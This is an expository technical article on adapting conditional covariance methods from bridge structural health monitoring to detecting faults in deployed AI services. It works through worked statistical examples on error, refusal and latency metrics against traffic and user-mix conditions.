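# Telling faults from normal changes in deployed AI systems with conditional covariance methods from structural health monitoring

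## Why a healthy system can look faulty

Conditional covariance methods are statistical tools for monitoring a system whose normal behaviour changes with its surroundings. Statisticians and engineers developed them for bridges, where temperature affects almost everything a sensor records. A cold night can change a bridge's vibration frequencies as much as structural damage does, so engineers have to work out whether a change in the measurements means that something has broken. Operators of deployed AI systems, meaning trained models that answer real users' requests, face a similar difficulty, because a quiet weekend can change a service's error rate as much as a software bug does.

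Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors and statistics to detect damage in bridges, buildings and machines. *Effects of environmental and operational variability on structural health monitoring* (Sohn, 2007) gives its basic objective as establishing whether damage is present from a structure's measured static or dynamic characteristics. The sensors record tilt, acceleration or strain, which is the change in a material's length relative to its original length. Engineers then reduce the recordings to a few damage-sensitive features, often the natural frequencies, which are the rates at which the structure vibrates when wind or traffic disturbs it.

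A frequency means little without something to compare it with. Engineers therefore set aside data from a reference period (Phase I), which they assume to be free of damage, and use it to work out what is normal and where to set the alarm limit. The monitor then checks data from the later monitoring period (Phase II) against this reference. If a crack was already present in Phase I, its effects become part of what counts as normal.

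An AI service produces comparable records, called telemetry, which are measurements of its own operation. They include the error rate (the share of requests that fail), the refusal rate (the share that the model declines to answer), the retry rate (the share that users or programs send again) and the response time. Operators usually summarize these measurements by hour.

### How temperature imitates damage and hides it

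Damage tends to make a structure less stiff, and a less stiff structure vibrates more slowly. Warmth can have the same effect. According to *Modelling variability in vibration-based PBSHM via a generalised population form* (2022), a warm day can therefore mimic damage, and a cold day, which stiffens the structure, can mask it. In one experiment described in that paper, damage lowered the natural frequencies by 2% to 11% at temperatures above freezing. Weather can easily cause changes of that size. Engineers damaged the Z24 bridge in Switzerland in controlled steps shortly before its demolition. The damage had an effect of about 7%, and temperature had a larger one, according to *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022).

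*Fault detection for linear parameter varying systems* (Viefhues, Döhler and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which temperature changes could both cause false alarms and hide a fault, so no single threshold could separate healthy from faulty. The simulation modelled a chain of eight masses joined by springs, took all its reference data at 10 °C, and defined a fault as a 2% loss of stiffness throughout the chain. Above 10 °C, the healthy chain gave high test values, which would have set off false alarms. Below 10 °C, the faulty chain gave lower values than the healthy one, because the cold restored some of the stiffness lost to the fault.

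In *Stochastic subspace-based damage detection of a temperature affected beam structure*, Viefhues, Döhler and colleagues (2021) tested a reinforced concrete beam in a climate chamber at five temperatures from −25 °C to 40 °C, first intact and then after loading it until it cracked. When the method used reference data from 5 °C alone and a threshold meant to allow at most 1% false alarms, the intact beam set off the alarm at all the other temperatures. Its test values there were indistinguishable from those of the damaged beam.

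Normal changes can also mimic or hide faults in an AI service. If weekend users send harder requests, the error rate of a healthy service rises, and an engineer looks for a bug that does not exist. If they send easier requests, a real bug may only raise Saturday's error rate to its usual weekday level, so no one notices it.

### Mean, variance, covariance and correlation

Other statistics change along with the averages. The table below illustrates this with invented hourly figures for two metrics from a healthy AI service.

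| | Weekday hours | Weekend hours |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: mean | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Error rate: standard deviation | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Retry rate: mean | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Retry rate: standard deviation | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Correlation of the two | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The mean is the ordinary average. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, measures the same spread in the metric's own units. This service's error rate is higher at weekends and varies about three times as much from hour to hour.

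Covariance describes how two metrics move together. For each hour, take the error rate's distance from its mean, multiply it by the retry rate's distance from its mean, and average the products over all hours. The result, σ₁₂, is positive if the two metrics tend to be high in the same hours. Its size depends on the units, so people usually prefer to look at the correlation,

ρ₁₂ = σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂),

which always lies between −1 and 1. In the table the covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 on weekdays and 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.48 at weekends, sixteen times as much, without any fault.

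A covariance matrix collects these numbers for any set of metrics, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. It holds three distinct numbers for two metrics and 36 for eight.

### The usual remedy and what it leaves behind

Engineers call the removal of harmless influences from their data "data normalisation". The popular way of doing it starts with the operating conditions, the measured circumstances that change the readings of a healthy system. For a bridge these are mainly temperature, for an AI service traffic, user mix, hour and season; the usual symbol is z. During the reference period engineers record the readings and z together and fit a regression, which gives the conditional mean m(z), the reading to expect at given conditions. When a new reading x arrives, they subtract the prediction and pass the remainder, x − m(z), to the alarm. (Some methods need no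 measurement of z at all.)

The regression can be as simple as a straight line, although for bridges the line often needs a bend near freezing point. In SHM, subtracting the regression's predictions from the data is called the "subtraction method". Biostatisticians adjust data for age and sex in the same way and call it residualisation.

*Confounder-adjusted Covariances of System Outputs and Applications to Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtraction corrects only the mean. Subtracting 2.6 from every weekend error rate lowers the readings but doesn't change their spread, or how closely the error rate rises and falls with the retry rate. Correcting only the mean therefore treats the remaining variation as the same under all conditions.

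Suppose the operator of the service in the table subtracts the right mean for weekdays and weekends, but then computes one standard deviation from all the remainders together. With five weekdays to two weekend days, that standard deviation is 0.36 points, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations is about 1.09 points. This limit is too tight at weekends. If the variation is normally distributed, the healthy service crosses it in about 7% of weekend hours, rather than the 0.3% she expected. The limit is also far too loose on weekdays. A bug that adds 0.6 points to the error rate has less than a 1% chance of raising the alarm in any given hour, compared with 50% under a limit based on weekday variation.

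Alarms that combine several metrics can also go wrong because of the correlations between those metrics. Such alarms commonly use the squared Mahalanobis distance, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of remainders and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula measures how far a set of readings lies from normal, in units of normal variation, and gives less weight to joint movements in metrics that usually move together. Suppose that in one weekend hour the error rate is 1.2 points above its weekend mean and the retry rate is 2 points above its own. Each is two weekend standard deviations high, but the two usually rise together at weekends, so the hour is ordinary. The squared distance is 4.4 with the weekend matrix and 12.1 with the pooled matrix. A limit that healthy readings should cross 1% of the time would be 9.2, so using the pooled matrix would trigger a false alarm.

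There is one case in which mean-only correction loses nothing. If two metrics u and v and the condition z jointly follow a normal distribution, the covariance of u and v at a given z is

σᵤᵥ − σᵤ_z σᵥ_z / σ_zz,

as Neumann and Gertheiss, in *Covariate-adjusted Association of Sensor Outputs for Structural Health Monitoring*, set out in 2022. The value of z appears nowhere in that expression, so one matrix serves for all conditions. Neumann and colleagues consider the assumption invalid for most real-world applications, and on the KW51 railway bridge in Belgium they found that about a quarter of the healthy readings below 2 °C still crossed a 1% limit after mean correction.

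The clearest example of the leftover effect comes from 36 strain sensors on the German icebreaker "Polarstern", which spent much of its 2019/2020 expedition drifting with the Arctic ice. In *Environmental Effect Compensation in SHM through Conditional Covariances*, Schlumbohm, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the correlations between every pair of sensors on the coldest quarter of days with those on the warmest quarter. The correlations differed, and they still differed after the researchers used a straight line to remove the temperature trend from each sensor. A poorly fitting line is unlikely to explain this, since a more flexible estimate showed that most of the trends were close to straight.

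It is less certain that temperature was the cause, because the cold days probably fell mostly during the ice drift, when the ship's situation may also have been different. The study included no damage, so it cannot be used to measure how much a full correction would improve detection.

### How the idea developed

Researchers spent two decades improving regressions. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) traces these methods from multiple linear regression in 1999 through support vector machines in 2005 to neural networks in 2012, all of which predict the mean.

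Their account credits the 2020 simulation by Viefhues and colleagues with helping to show that conditions such as temperature also affect covariances. This gives the simulation too much credit, because it varied at random, not with temperature, the covariance of the random forces that shook the masses. Viefhues and colleagues came closer a year later in the beam experiment. They took reference data at three temperatures and interpolated both the reference model and the covariance matrix of their test to match the current temperature. They could then tell the intact beam from the damaged one at all five temperatures tested. Because they adjusted both the model and the matrix, the experiment doesn't show how much adjusting the covariance contributed.

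Meanwhile, Neumann and Gertheiss were still subtracting means. In their work with 19 strain sensors on a German motorway bridge, they acknowledged that this method might miss effects on the covariance and said they would switch to conditional covariances, which are covariance matrices for given operating conditions. They did so in a paper with Wittenberg and Mendler, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and a journal article in 2025. The paper treats the matrix as a continuous function of temperature, Σ(z), so engineers no longer need a separate experiment at each of a few fixed temperatures. On two real bridges, the correlations between sensors or between frequencies changed with temperature and were mostly strongest in the cold. Neumann and colleagues add that the cause could be the structure or temperature-sensitive measuring equipment. Operators of AI services should also consider their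 measuring equipment as a possible cause, since a logging system can behave differently under load.

Other papers soon refined the method. *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (2025) compares two ways of expressing the uncertainty in the estimated covariance matrix. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (Neumann, 2026) converts the corrected data back into sensor readings, with the effect of temperature removed from both the mean and the covariance.

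For AI services, the more important step was extending the method from one operating condition to several, because traffic, user mix and hour always affect a service together. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) models the covariances of the KW51 frequencies as a function of both temperature and humidity. The correlations were highest in cold, humid weather, but the estimates for freezing days are uncertain because they rest on few readings. A few months later, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss compared five ways of estimating Σ(z) under several conditions.

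### From bridges to AI services

The methods work on numerical data from any source, so an operator can apply them to an AI system's telemetry once each part of the bridge problem has a counterpart in that system.

| Bridge | AI service |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading or natural frequency | Telemetry metric, such as hourly error rate |
| Temperature and humidity | Traffic, user mix, hour and season |
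| Damage | Fault |
| Retrofit | Model release |

Researchers cannot damage a working railway bridge for an experiment, so they have used the 2019 retrofit of the KW51 bridge, which deliberately altered the structure, as a stand-in for damage. A model release is also a deliberate change. It can alter every metric without anything being wrong, and afterwards data from the old reference period may no longer represent a healthy service.

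The left column is based on measurements from real structures, while the right column is so far based on analogy, which may not hold everywhere. A fault in an AI service can drive users away or cause a flood of retries, changing the traffic that the monitor is supposed to adjust for, whereas a crack in a bridge doesn't change the weather. An AI service may also get a new model before its operators have observed it for a full season, while a bridge may stand for years between retrofits, long enough to record a full range of temperatures. The formulas carry over unchanged, but we need to establish how far the rest of the analogy holds before anyone relies on such a monitor.

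## Choosing the metrics and the operating conditions

Every hour the monitor receives two sets of numbers, the metrics and the operating conditions. On a bridge, strain is clearly a metric and temperature an operating condition. The choice is harder for an AI service because some measurements, such as the number of requests, could go in either set.

### Metrics

A metric is only useful if it changes when something breaks. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reviewed 156 severe incidents in Microsoft services that run large language models. The service returned the general server error code in about 74% of them and the timeout code in another 10%. An error rate broken down by code would have shown most of these incidents, although the sample leaves out any fault that nobody noticed.

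Error codes are much less useful when a request succeeds but the answer is bad. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users complained, but at first the company could not tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. It has since added tests for unexpected characters. An operator therefore needs at least one metric that depends on the content of the answers.

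Response time is more informative when split into two parts. Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Parallelism*, use the time to first token and the time per output token. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, found that the total time rises with the length of the answer, while the time to first token depends mainly on the length of the prompt. If users start asking for longer answers, the total time rises even in a healthy service.

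Operators can also send the service the same test prompts every hour, so that changes in user mix cannot affect the score directly, although other factors still can. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Periodic patterns, consistent with a daily rhythm that varies over the week, explained about 20% of the variance in the average score and moved it by 0.14 from peak to trough on a scale from 0 to 1. Server load is a possible cause, but the researchers did not measure it, and they tested only one task on one model.

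Test prompts also need many repetitions. Individual scores in that experiment had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.08. Reducing that to 0.02 would take about 170 runs.

| Metric | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, by code | Available at once for every request | Misses bad answers that arrive without an error |
| Time to first token, time per output token | React quickly to overload | Also depend on prompt length and caching |
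| Answer length | Can reveal answers that break off or run on | Drifts as people use the service differently |
| Refusal rate | Reacts to changes in the model's behaviour | Needs a classifier; depends on what users ask |
| Retry rate, requests per user | Close to what users experience | Rephrased questions are hard to recognise as retries |
| User ratings | Can reflect faults that no other metric covers | Sparse and noisy |
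| Score on fixed test prompts | Independent of user mix | Covers few tasks; each run costs money |

Metrics must not duplicate one another exactly. For example, the success rate is always 100% minus the error rate, so a covariance matrix that contains both has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires.

The operator also has to decide how finely to divide the service. About 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint (an address at which the service accepts requests), and an average over all endpoints would dilute such a fault. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, had each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It makes sense to record product, model version and endpoint with every metric and to monitor the large slices separately. Small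 slices remain a problem. Ranganathan and colleagues list low traffic among the reasons for late detection.

### What real traffic looks like

The trace that Nixon and colleagues studied covers the year from April 2025 to April 2026. It contains 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models, on a platform that hosts public models and customers' own. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC), especially on weekdays.

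These cycles lasted all year, but much else changed. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn and then declined. The number of models in use on a given day grew from under 100 to over 400 before settling somewhat lower. Requests shifted from text completion toward chat, different models came to dominate, and the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. A baseline for Tuesday at 3 pm from May 2025 would have poorly predicted the same hour the following March.

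In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to more than 50 models over four months on another platform, a global marketplace. They saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, which they attributed to the platform's worldwide coverage. But within five-minute windows, the number of requests per second varied most late at night and least around midday. An operator who checked only the average volume would miss this daily pattern.

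Neither trace gives much detail about what users wanted. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and some school-related subjects declined in summer. Work was the most common topic on desktop computers from 8 am to 5 pm, while health was the most common on phones at every hour, so the mix of tasks at a given hour depends on the device.

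Programming was also much more common in January than in September. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that existing users broadened their habits and that less technical people joined. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) supports the second explanation. It found that overall trends in Bing Copilot use reflected differences between users who started at different dates, not changes in individual users. Nixon and colleagues likewise found that people who joined later tended to send longer prompts. The share of recent joiners may therefore be worth measuring.

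The clock is thus a poor substitute for measured traffic and user mix. Engineers monitoring a bridge measure its temperature rather than estimate it from the calendar. Another drawback is that fault rates also vary with time. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that web and cloud services fail more on weekdays than at weekends, and more in the evening on the US East Coast. Any faults that went unnoticed in the reference period probably fell disproportionately in those hours, and a monitor that conditions on the hour would treat them as normal.

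The clock does have one great advantage, which is that no fault can change it. The same isn't true of traffic.

### When a fault changes its own conditions

On a bridge, the causal arrows from temperature and from damage meet only at the sensor:

temperature → vibration frequency ← damage

A faulty model changes its own traffic, because users retry, rephrase or leave. Request volume then has two causes:

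demand → request volume → response time

fault → bad answers → repeated questions → request volume

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in medicine in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They consider a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and the model's warnings look less accurate than they were. Feng and colleagues also note that patients may join or leave a hospital system because of how well the algorithm performs.

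An invented example shows how this affects a monitor. In a typical hour, 5,000 people use a service and send two requests each. The mean response time is 2.0 seconds at 10,000 requests and rises by 0.2 seconds with every further 1,000. At any volume, the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds. Then a bug makes the model misread some questions. The answers arrive without error codes, so the error rate doesn't change, but people rephrase and ask again. Volume climbs to 13,000 requests, which raises the response time to 2.6 seconds.

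A monitor that conditions on request volume predicts a response time of 2.6 seconds at 13,000 requests. The observed time is also 2.6 seconds, so the difference is zero and the monitor raises no alarm. Slow responses were the only sign of the bug in its metrics, and the adjustment removed that sign.

If the operator conditions on the number of users instead, the monitor predicts 2.0 seconds for 5,000 users, so the response time is 0.6 seconds too high. This comparison is somewhat noisier, because some groups of 5,000 people send more requests than others. If this variation has a standard deviation of 500 requests, the standard deviation of the response time rises from 0.1 to 0.14 seconds. The 0.6-second excess is then 4.2 standard deviations, still well above a limit of three. A surge to 6,500 users would also produce 13,000 requests and a response time of 2.6 seconds, but the monitor would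 predict it and raise no alarm.

### The rule for choosing conditions

The general case needs only a little algebra. Let z₀ be the conditions that would have held without the fault and z₁ the conditions that hold with it. Let δ be the whole change that the fault causes in the mean of the metrics, so that their mean is now m(z₀) + δ. The monitor subtracts m(z₁), which leaves

m(z₀) + δ − m(z₁) = δ − [m(z₁) − m(z₀)].

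The bracket is the shift that the monitor attributes to the changed conditions. In the example it equals δ, 0.6 seconds, so none of δ remains to be detected. If the fault cannot change the conditions, z₁ equals z₀, the bracket is zero, and all of δ remains. The monitor also uses Σ(z₀) rather than the covariance matrix for a busier service, which may allow for more variation and so make the fault harder to detect.

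The rule is therefore to condition on what the fault cannot change, or on values measured before the model acts.

Sometimes conditioning on volume would have helped. For example, a bug might slow every response by 0.6 seconds, so that the 5,000 users give up early and send only 7,000 requests. The lighter load shortens responses by the same amount, so the response time stays at 2.0 seconds. The problem is visible only when that time is compared with the 1.4 seconds that is normal for 7,000 requests.

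The operator can keep that comparison by moving volume from the conditions to the metrics. For volume v and response time t, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits into two parts:

d² = (v − expected v)² / σᵥ² + (t − t expected at that volume)² / σₜ|ᵥ²

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of volume for a given number of users, 500 requests, and σₜ|ᵥ is the standard deviation of response time at a given volume, 0.1 seconds. The first term checks the volume itself, and the second is the comparison that conditioning on volume would have made. For the bug that caused repeated questions, d² is 36 + 0 = 36, and for the bug that made people give up, it is 36 + 36 = 72. Both values exceed 9.2, the 1% limit for two metrics, so the monitor catches both bugs.

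"Before the model acts" must be read strictly. In a conversation, each new request usually includes the earlier answers, so a bug that lengthens answers also lengthens every prompt after the first. Last week's traffic is unaffected only if the fault is less than a week old. One of the bugs that Anthropic described began on August 5, and the company deployed the fix about a month later, on September 4.

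The same bug shows how a fault can change a technical condition. It sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, at first 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model and 16% in the worst hour. Conditioning on the share of traffic at those servers could have made the rise look like a run of long documents. The length of the first message, recorded before routing, would have shown no such run. The share of traffic at each group of servers therefore belongs among the metrics rather than the conditions.

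| Condition | For | Can a fault change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour, weekday, season, public holidays | Known in advance | No |
| Number of users | Measures demand without counting retries | Slowly, if users leave |
| Shares by product, language or device | Usually known before the model answers | Slowly, if one group leaves |
| Length and topic of first messages | Indicate how hard the work is | Slowly, as users learn what fails |
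| Share of batch jobs | Explains sudden bursts | Yes, if programs resend failed jobs |
| Request volume | Measures load directly | Yes, within minutes |
| Server group, cache use | Explain response times | Yes, through routing faults |

The table includes batch jobs because their traffic differs so much from that of people. Hidayetoglu and colleagues report that batch requests usually arrive in groups of thousands to millions, and that mixing them with chat and other interactive requests makes the load highly bursty.

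### What practitioners record

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring machine learning systems and found 20 recurring ways of using context, meaning information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and correct answers. As context, 25 of the studies used numerical measurements of the technical system and its results, such as the model's age or the revenue it brought in, and 19 used membership of groups, such as age bands or important customers. Because the review covered published research, it reflects everyday practice only indirectly.

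Only ten studies recorded outside circumstances such as weather or time of day. These are the closest match to the operating conditions this method needs, and Leest and colleagues define outside influences much as the rule does, as factors that affect the system but are not affected by it. Finance teams, for example, used time of day and season to separate natural fluctuations from real anomalies. In work on detecting changes in data, engineers mostly consulted outside measurements after an alarm to find its cause, whereas a conditional covariance model uses them to decide whether to raise one.

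The survey also found that engineers often document their monitoring rules only in Slack conversations or personal notes. Operators will find the list of conditions easier to revise if they record why each condition is in the model and how a fault might change it.

### Conditions that are missing, late or private

Some conditions go unmeasured. For example, a competitor's advertising campaign may draw away one kind of user without appearing in any log. The variation this causes stays in the remainders, which makes Σ(z) larger and the alarm less sensitive. Hour and weekday are still useful here because they capture whatever part of the unmeasured conditions repeats regularly.

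Other conditions are known only after a delay. Zhang and colleagues, for example, worked offline to classify what users wanted in a random sample of 100,000 requests. A live monitor could use yesterday's mix of tasks or a faster, less accurate classifier, but the reference data needs to use the same method. If the model is fitted to final labels and then given provisional ones, the monitor may flag the difference in labelling as a fault.

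Privacy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the monitor needs only the hourly share of conversations on each topic, not the conversations themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used automatic classifiers to identify topics in conversations stripped of personal details, and no researcher read the conversations. For monitoring, the classifier should take only the user's first message as input, because a fault in the model's replies could otherwise change the topic it assigns.

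### How many conditions to use

The bridge studies adjusted for temperature and later also for humidity. An AI service has dozens of operating conditions it could adjust for, but each added condition splits the reference data among more combinations, so most operators will have to adjust for only a few.

User mix adds the most variables, since every language or product has its own share. One way to reduce these shares to a single index is to multiply each by the group's error rate in the reference period and add up the results. If 60% of requests come from a group with a 1% error rate and 40% from a group with a 4% rate, the index is 2.2%. The index is crude because two mixes with the same value can still differ in how much their error rates vary.

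For each remaining candidate, the operator can compare healthy hours when the condition is high with healthy hours when it is low, after adjusting for the conditions already chosen. If the means, spreads and correlations of the metrics are about the same in both groups, the operator can drop the condition. A reasonable first list of conditions would be the number of users, the mix index, the share of batch jobs and the hour. The operator should count each batch job only when it is first submitted, so that automatic retries don't inflate the share.

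## How traffic and user mix change variances and correlations

Traffic and user mix change how much an AI service's metrics vary and how closely they move together. An operator can calculate much of this effect before fitting a model, because an hourly rate is an average over the requests that arrived that hour.

### Counting noise

An error rate varies by chance even when nothing about the service changes. Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, and count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each result then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n results has variance

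p(1 − p)/n.

At p = 2%, the standard deviation is 0.14 points with 10,000 requests in the hour and 0.7 points with 400. A limit of three standard deviations is therefore 0.42 points in the busy hour. If the operator kept that limit at night, when only 400 requests arrive per hour, a healthy service would cross it in more than half of those hours. Monitoring each endpoint separately raises the standard deviation in the same way, since 10,000 requests spread evenly over 25 endpoints leave 400 for each. For an average response time, the variance between individual requests replaces p(1 − p).

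A fault can change request volume, but volume is still safe to use in this formula because it determines only how precisely the hour's requests measure the rate. If a fault caused many retries, the limits would become slightly narrower, so the retries could not mask the fault.

Low traffic also weakens correlations. Take two metrics that average 2%, and suppose their underlying rates vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. Independent counting noise adds to each variance but not to the covariance. With 10,000 requests each variance is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, and the correlation between the measured rates is 0.66. With 400 requests each variance is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and the correlation drops to 0.12. (Errors and refusals are not quite independent, because a request that the service refuses cannot also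 fail, but at these rates that creates a correlation of only −0.02.)

### More variation than counting predicts

Most real metrics vary more than counting noise alone would predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* illustrates this with 20 weeks of data from major emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service. About 279,000 patients came in an average week, and staff saw 95.3% of them within four hours. With so many patients, counting noise is only 0.04 percentage points. A control chart with limits at three times that noise would flag 16 of the 20 weeks, even though the percentage normally moved by about half a point from one week to the next.

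Engineers at Western Electric knew of the problem in the 1950s, according to Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*. They advised setting the limits from the differences between successive points and ignoring the counting formula. The drawback is that a small sample then gets the same limits as a large one. Laney's p′ chart ("p prime") uses both sources of information:

1. Divide each period's distance from the average rate by that period's own counting standard deviation, σᵢ.
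2. Average the absolute differences between successive results and divide by 1.128, which converts an average difference into a standard deviation. Call the answer f.
3. Set the limits at the average rate ± 3fσᵢ.

For the emergency departments, f is about 10.7, which widens the limits from 0.12 to about 1.3 points on either side of the average, and no week falls outside them. If chance variation in the counts explains all the variation, f is close to 1 and the chart is nearly the same as an ordinary one.

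An operator should be careful with the second step when using hourly data. Nixon and colleagues found that a model's busy periods tend to follow one another, as do its quiet periods. If a metric behaves the same way, its values in successive hours differ less than its values in hours chosen at random, and f comes out too small. With a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring hours, f would be half its correct value.

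The p′ chart also assumes that the extra variation shrinks as traffic grows, which is right if requests fail in groups. If programs send requests in batches of four, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the failure rate over 10,000 requests varies as much as it would over 2,500 independent ones. Its standard deviation doubles from 0.14 to 0.28 percentage points. With 400 requests, it doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

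Other causes, such as unusually hard questions, affect a whole hour at once. This variation doesn't shrink as traffic grows, so the operator should add a fixed variance instead of multiplying. Adding a cause with a standard deviation of 0.24 points also raises the busy hour's standard deviation to 0.28 points, but raises the quiet hour's only to 0.74. The operator therefore needs to check quiet hours as well as busy ones to tell which correction is right.

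*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes both corrections for comparing hospitals' death rates. The paper applies three methods to heart surgery data from 41 hospitals. One method corrects for overdispersion, and the other two include a separate variance between hospitals. The results were generally similar, but the methods flagged three hospitals in total and agreed on only one, so the choice of method can matter in borderline cases.

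### User mix

Changes in who is using the service can also create correlations. For metrics x and conditions z, the law of total covariance is

Cov(x) = E[Cov(x|z)] + Cov(E[x|z]).

Here E means an average and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average of Σ(z), the variation that remains when the conditions are fixed. The second is the covariance of the conditional means m(z), which change with the conditions.

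Suppose a service has two groups of users, developers and consumers, and its operator tracks the refusal rate and the tool-error rate. The tool-error rate is the share of requests in which a tool the model calls, such as a web search, returns an error. Developers have a refusal rate of 2% and a tool-error rate of 6%, while consumers have rates of 5% and 2%. If s is the consumers' share of requests, the expected refusal rate is (2 + 3s)% and the expected tool-error rate is (6 − 4s)%. When s is fixed, the two metrics vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

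On weekdays the consumers' share rises and falls with office hours, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At weekends it is steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The law gives these results:

| | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: variance | 0.09 + 9 × 0.10² = 0.18 | 0.09 + 9 × 0.02² = 0.094 |
| Tool-error rate: variance | 0.16 + 16 × 0.10² = 0.32 | 0.16 + 16 × 0.02² = 0.166 |
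| Covariance | −12 × 0.10² = −0.12 | −12 × 0.02² = −0.005 |
| Correlation | −0.5 | −0.04 |

The model has not changed between the two columns, and neither group gets better or worse service. An engineer without a record of the groups might still mistake the jump in correlation for a fault.

If the operator measures the mix, mean-only correction solves the problem. Subtracting 2 + 3s and 6 − 4s leaves uncorrelated remainders with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, however much the share varies, so one covariance matrix is enough. The counting noise in the refusal rate still depends a little on the mix, because consumers' requests are refused more often. Raising their share from 40% to 60% increases the variance of this noise by 18%, but the operator can calculate that change too.

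Without a record of the mix, the operator could fit one covariance matrix for weekdays and another for weekends, the simplest kind of conditional covariance. This gives the right number of false alarms but makes some faults harder to detect. Suppose a weekday bug raises the refusal rate by 0.9 points and lowers the tool-error rate by 1.2, just as a 30-point rise in the consumers' share would. If the operator measures the mix and corrects for it, the shift has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 + 9 = 18, above the 1% limit of 9.2. With only the weekday matrix, the squared distance is 6, below the limit. A bug that raised the two rates by 0.9 and 1.2 points would have a squared distance of 18 either way, because no change in this mix moves both rates in the same direction.

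### Evidence from real traffic

In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanism in traffic at Alibaba's cloud service. They analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models. One of the smaller models had 2,412 clients, each an individual user or an application built on the service, and 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. Over 48 hours, the largest clients' habits, such as typical prompt length, changed little while their request rates rose and fell. The average prompt got shorter between midnight and morning, as one large client with short prompts became more active.

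This evidence comes mainly from matching the timing of clients' activity with changes in the total. It covers prompt lengths, answer lengths and arrival times, and we don't know how far refusals or tool errors follow the same pattern. It seems common for a few clients to send most of the traffic. Nixon and colleagues found that most models on their platform, including many heavily used ones, got most of their requests from relatively few users. Traffic on one of Alibaba's reasoning models was more dispersed, but ten of its 25,913 clients still sent half the requests.

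An operator with a few dominant clients should therefore record each client's share of traffic before widening any limits. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* similarly advises adding missing variables first when analyzing disease rates, and using a statistical correction for overdispersion only as a last resort. The added variable can be a proxy for a cause. If there are no data on seat belt use, for example, a similar kind of risk-taking can stand in for it. In an AI service, device type might stand in for an unrecorded user group.

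With more than two groups, a single mix index based on error rates no longer shows how the mix affects refusals. The operator needs one index per metric, calculated from each group's usual rate for that metric. Hospital statisticians go further and add up every patient's predicted risk of death to get the hospital's expected number of deaths. Pavlou and colleagues note that even then, imperfect adjustment often leaves overdispersion.

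### What is left for conditional covariance

Some of that remaining variation comes from differences within the recorded groups. The "developers" group may include both students and a company that runs automated tests every weekday. If their shares of the group's traffic vary more on some days than on others, Σ(z) still changes with the day, for the same reason as in the example.

Load on shared infrastructure also changes correlations. Two endpoints that run on the same servers slow down together when those servers are overloaded. Suppose each endpoint's time to first token has independent variation with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and a shared queue adds a delay with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds under light load and 100 under heavy load. The correlation between the endpoints is then 10²/(10² + 50²) ≈ 0.04 under light load and 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8 under heavy load.

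Those figures are invented, but real servers can have a similar threshold. Nixon and colleagues studied the slowest tenth of requests to one popular model. The time to first token rose sharply once a server's load passed a high level, especially for long prompts, while the time spent generating the rest of the answer hardly changed. Load may therefore strengthen some correlations and leave others unchanged, which a single scaling factor cannot reproduce.

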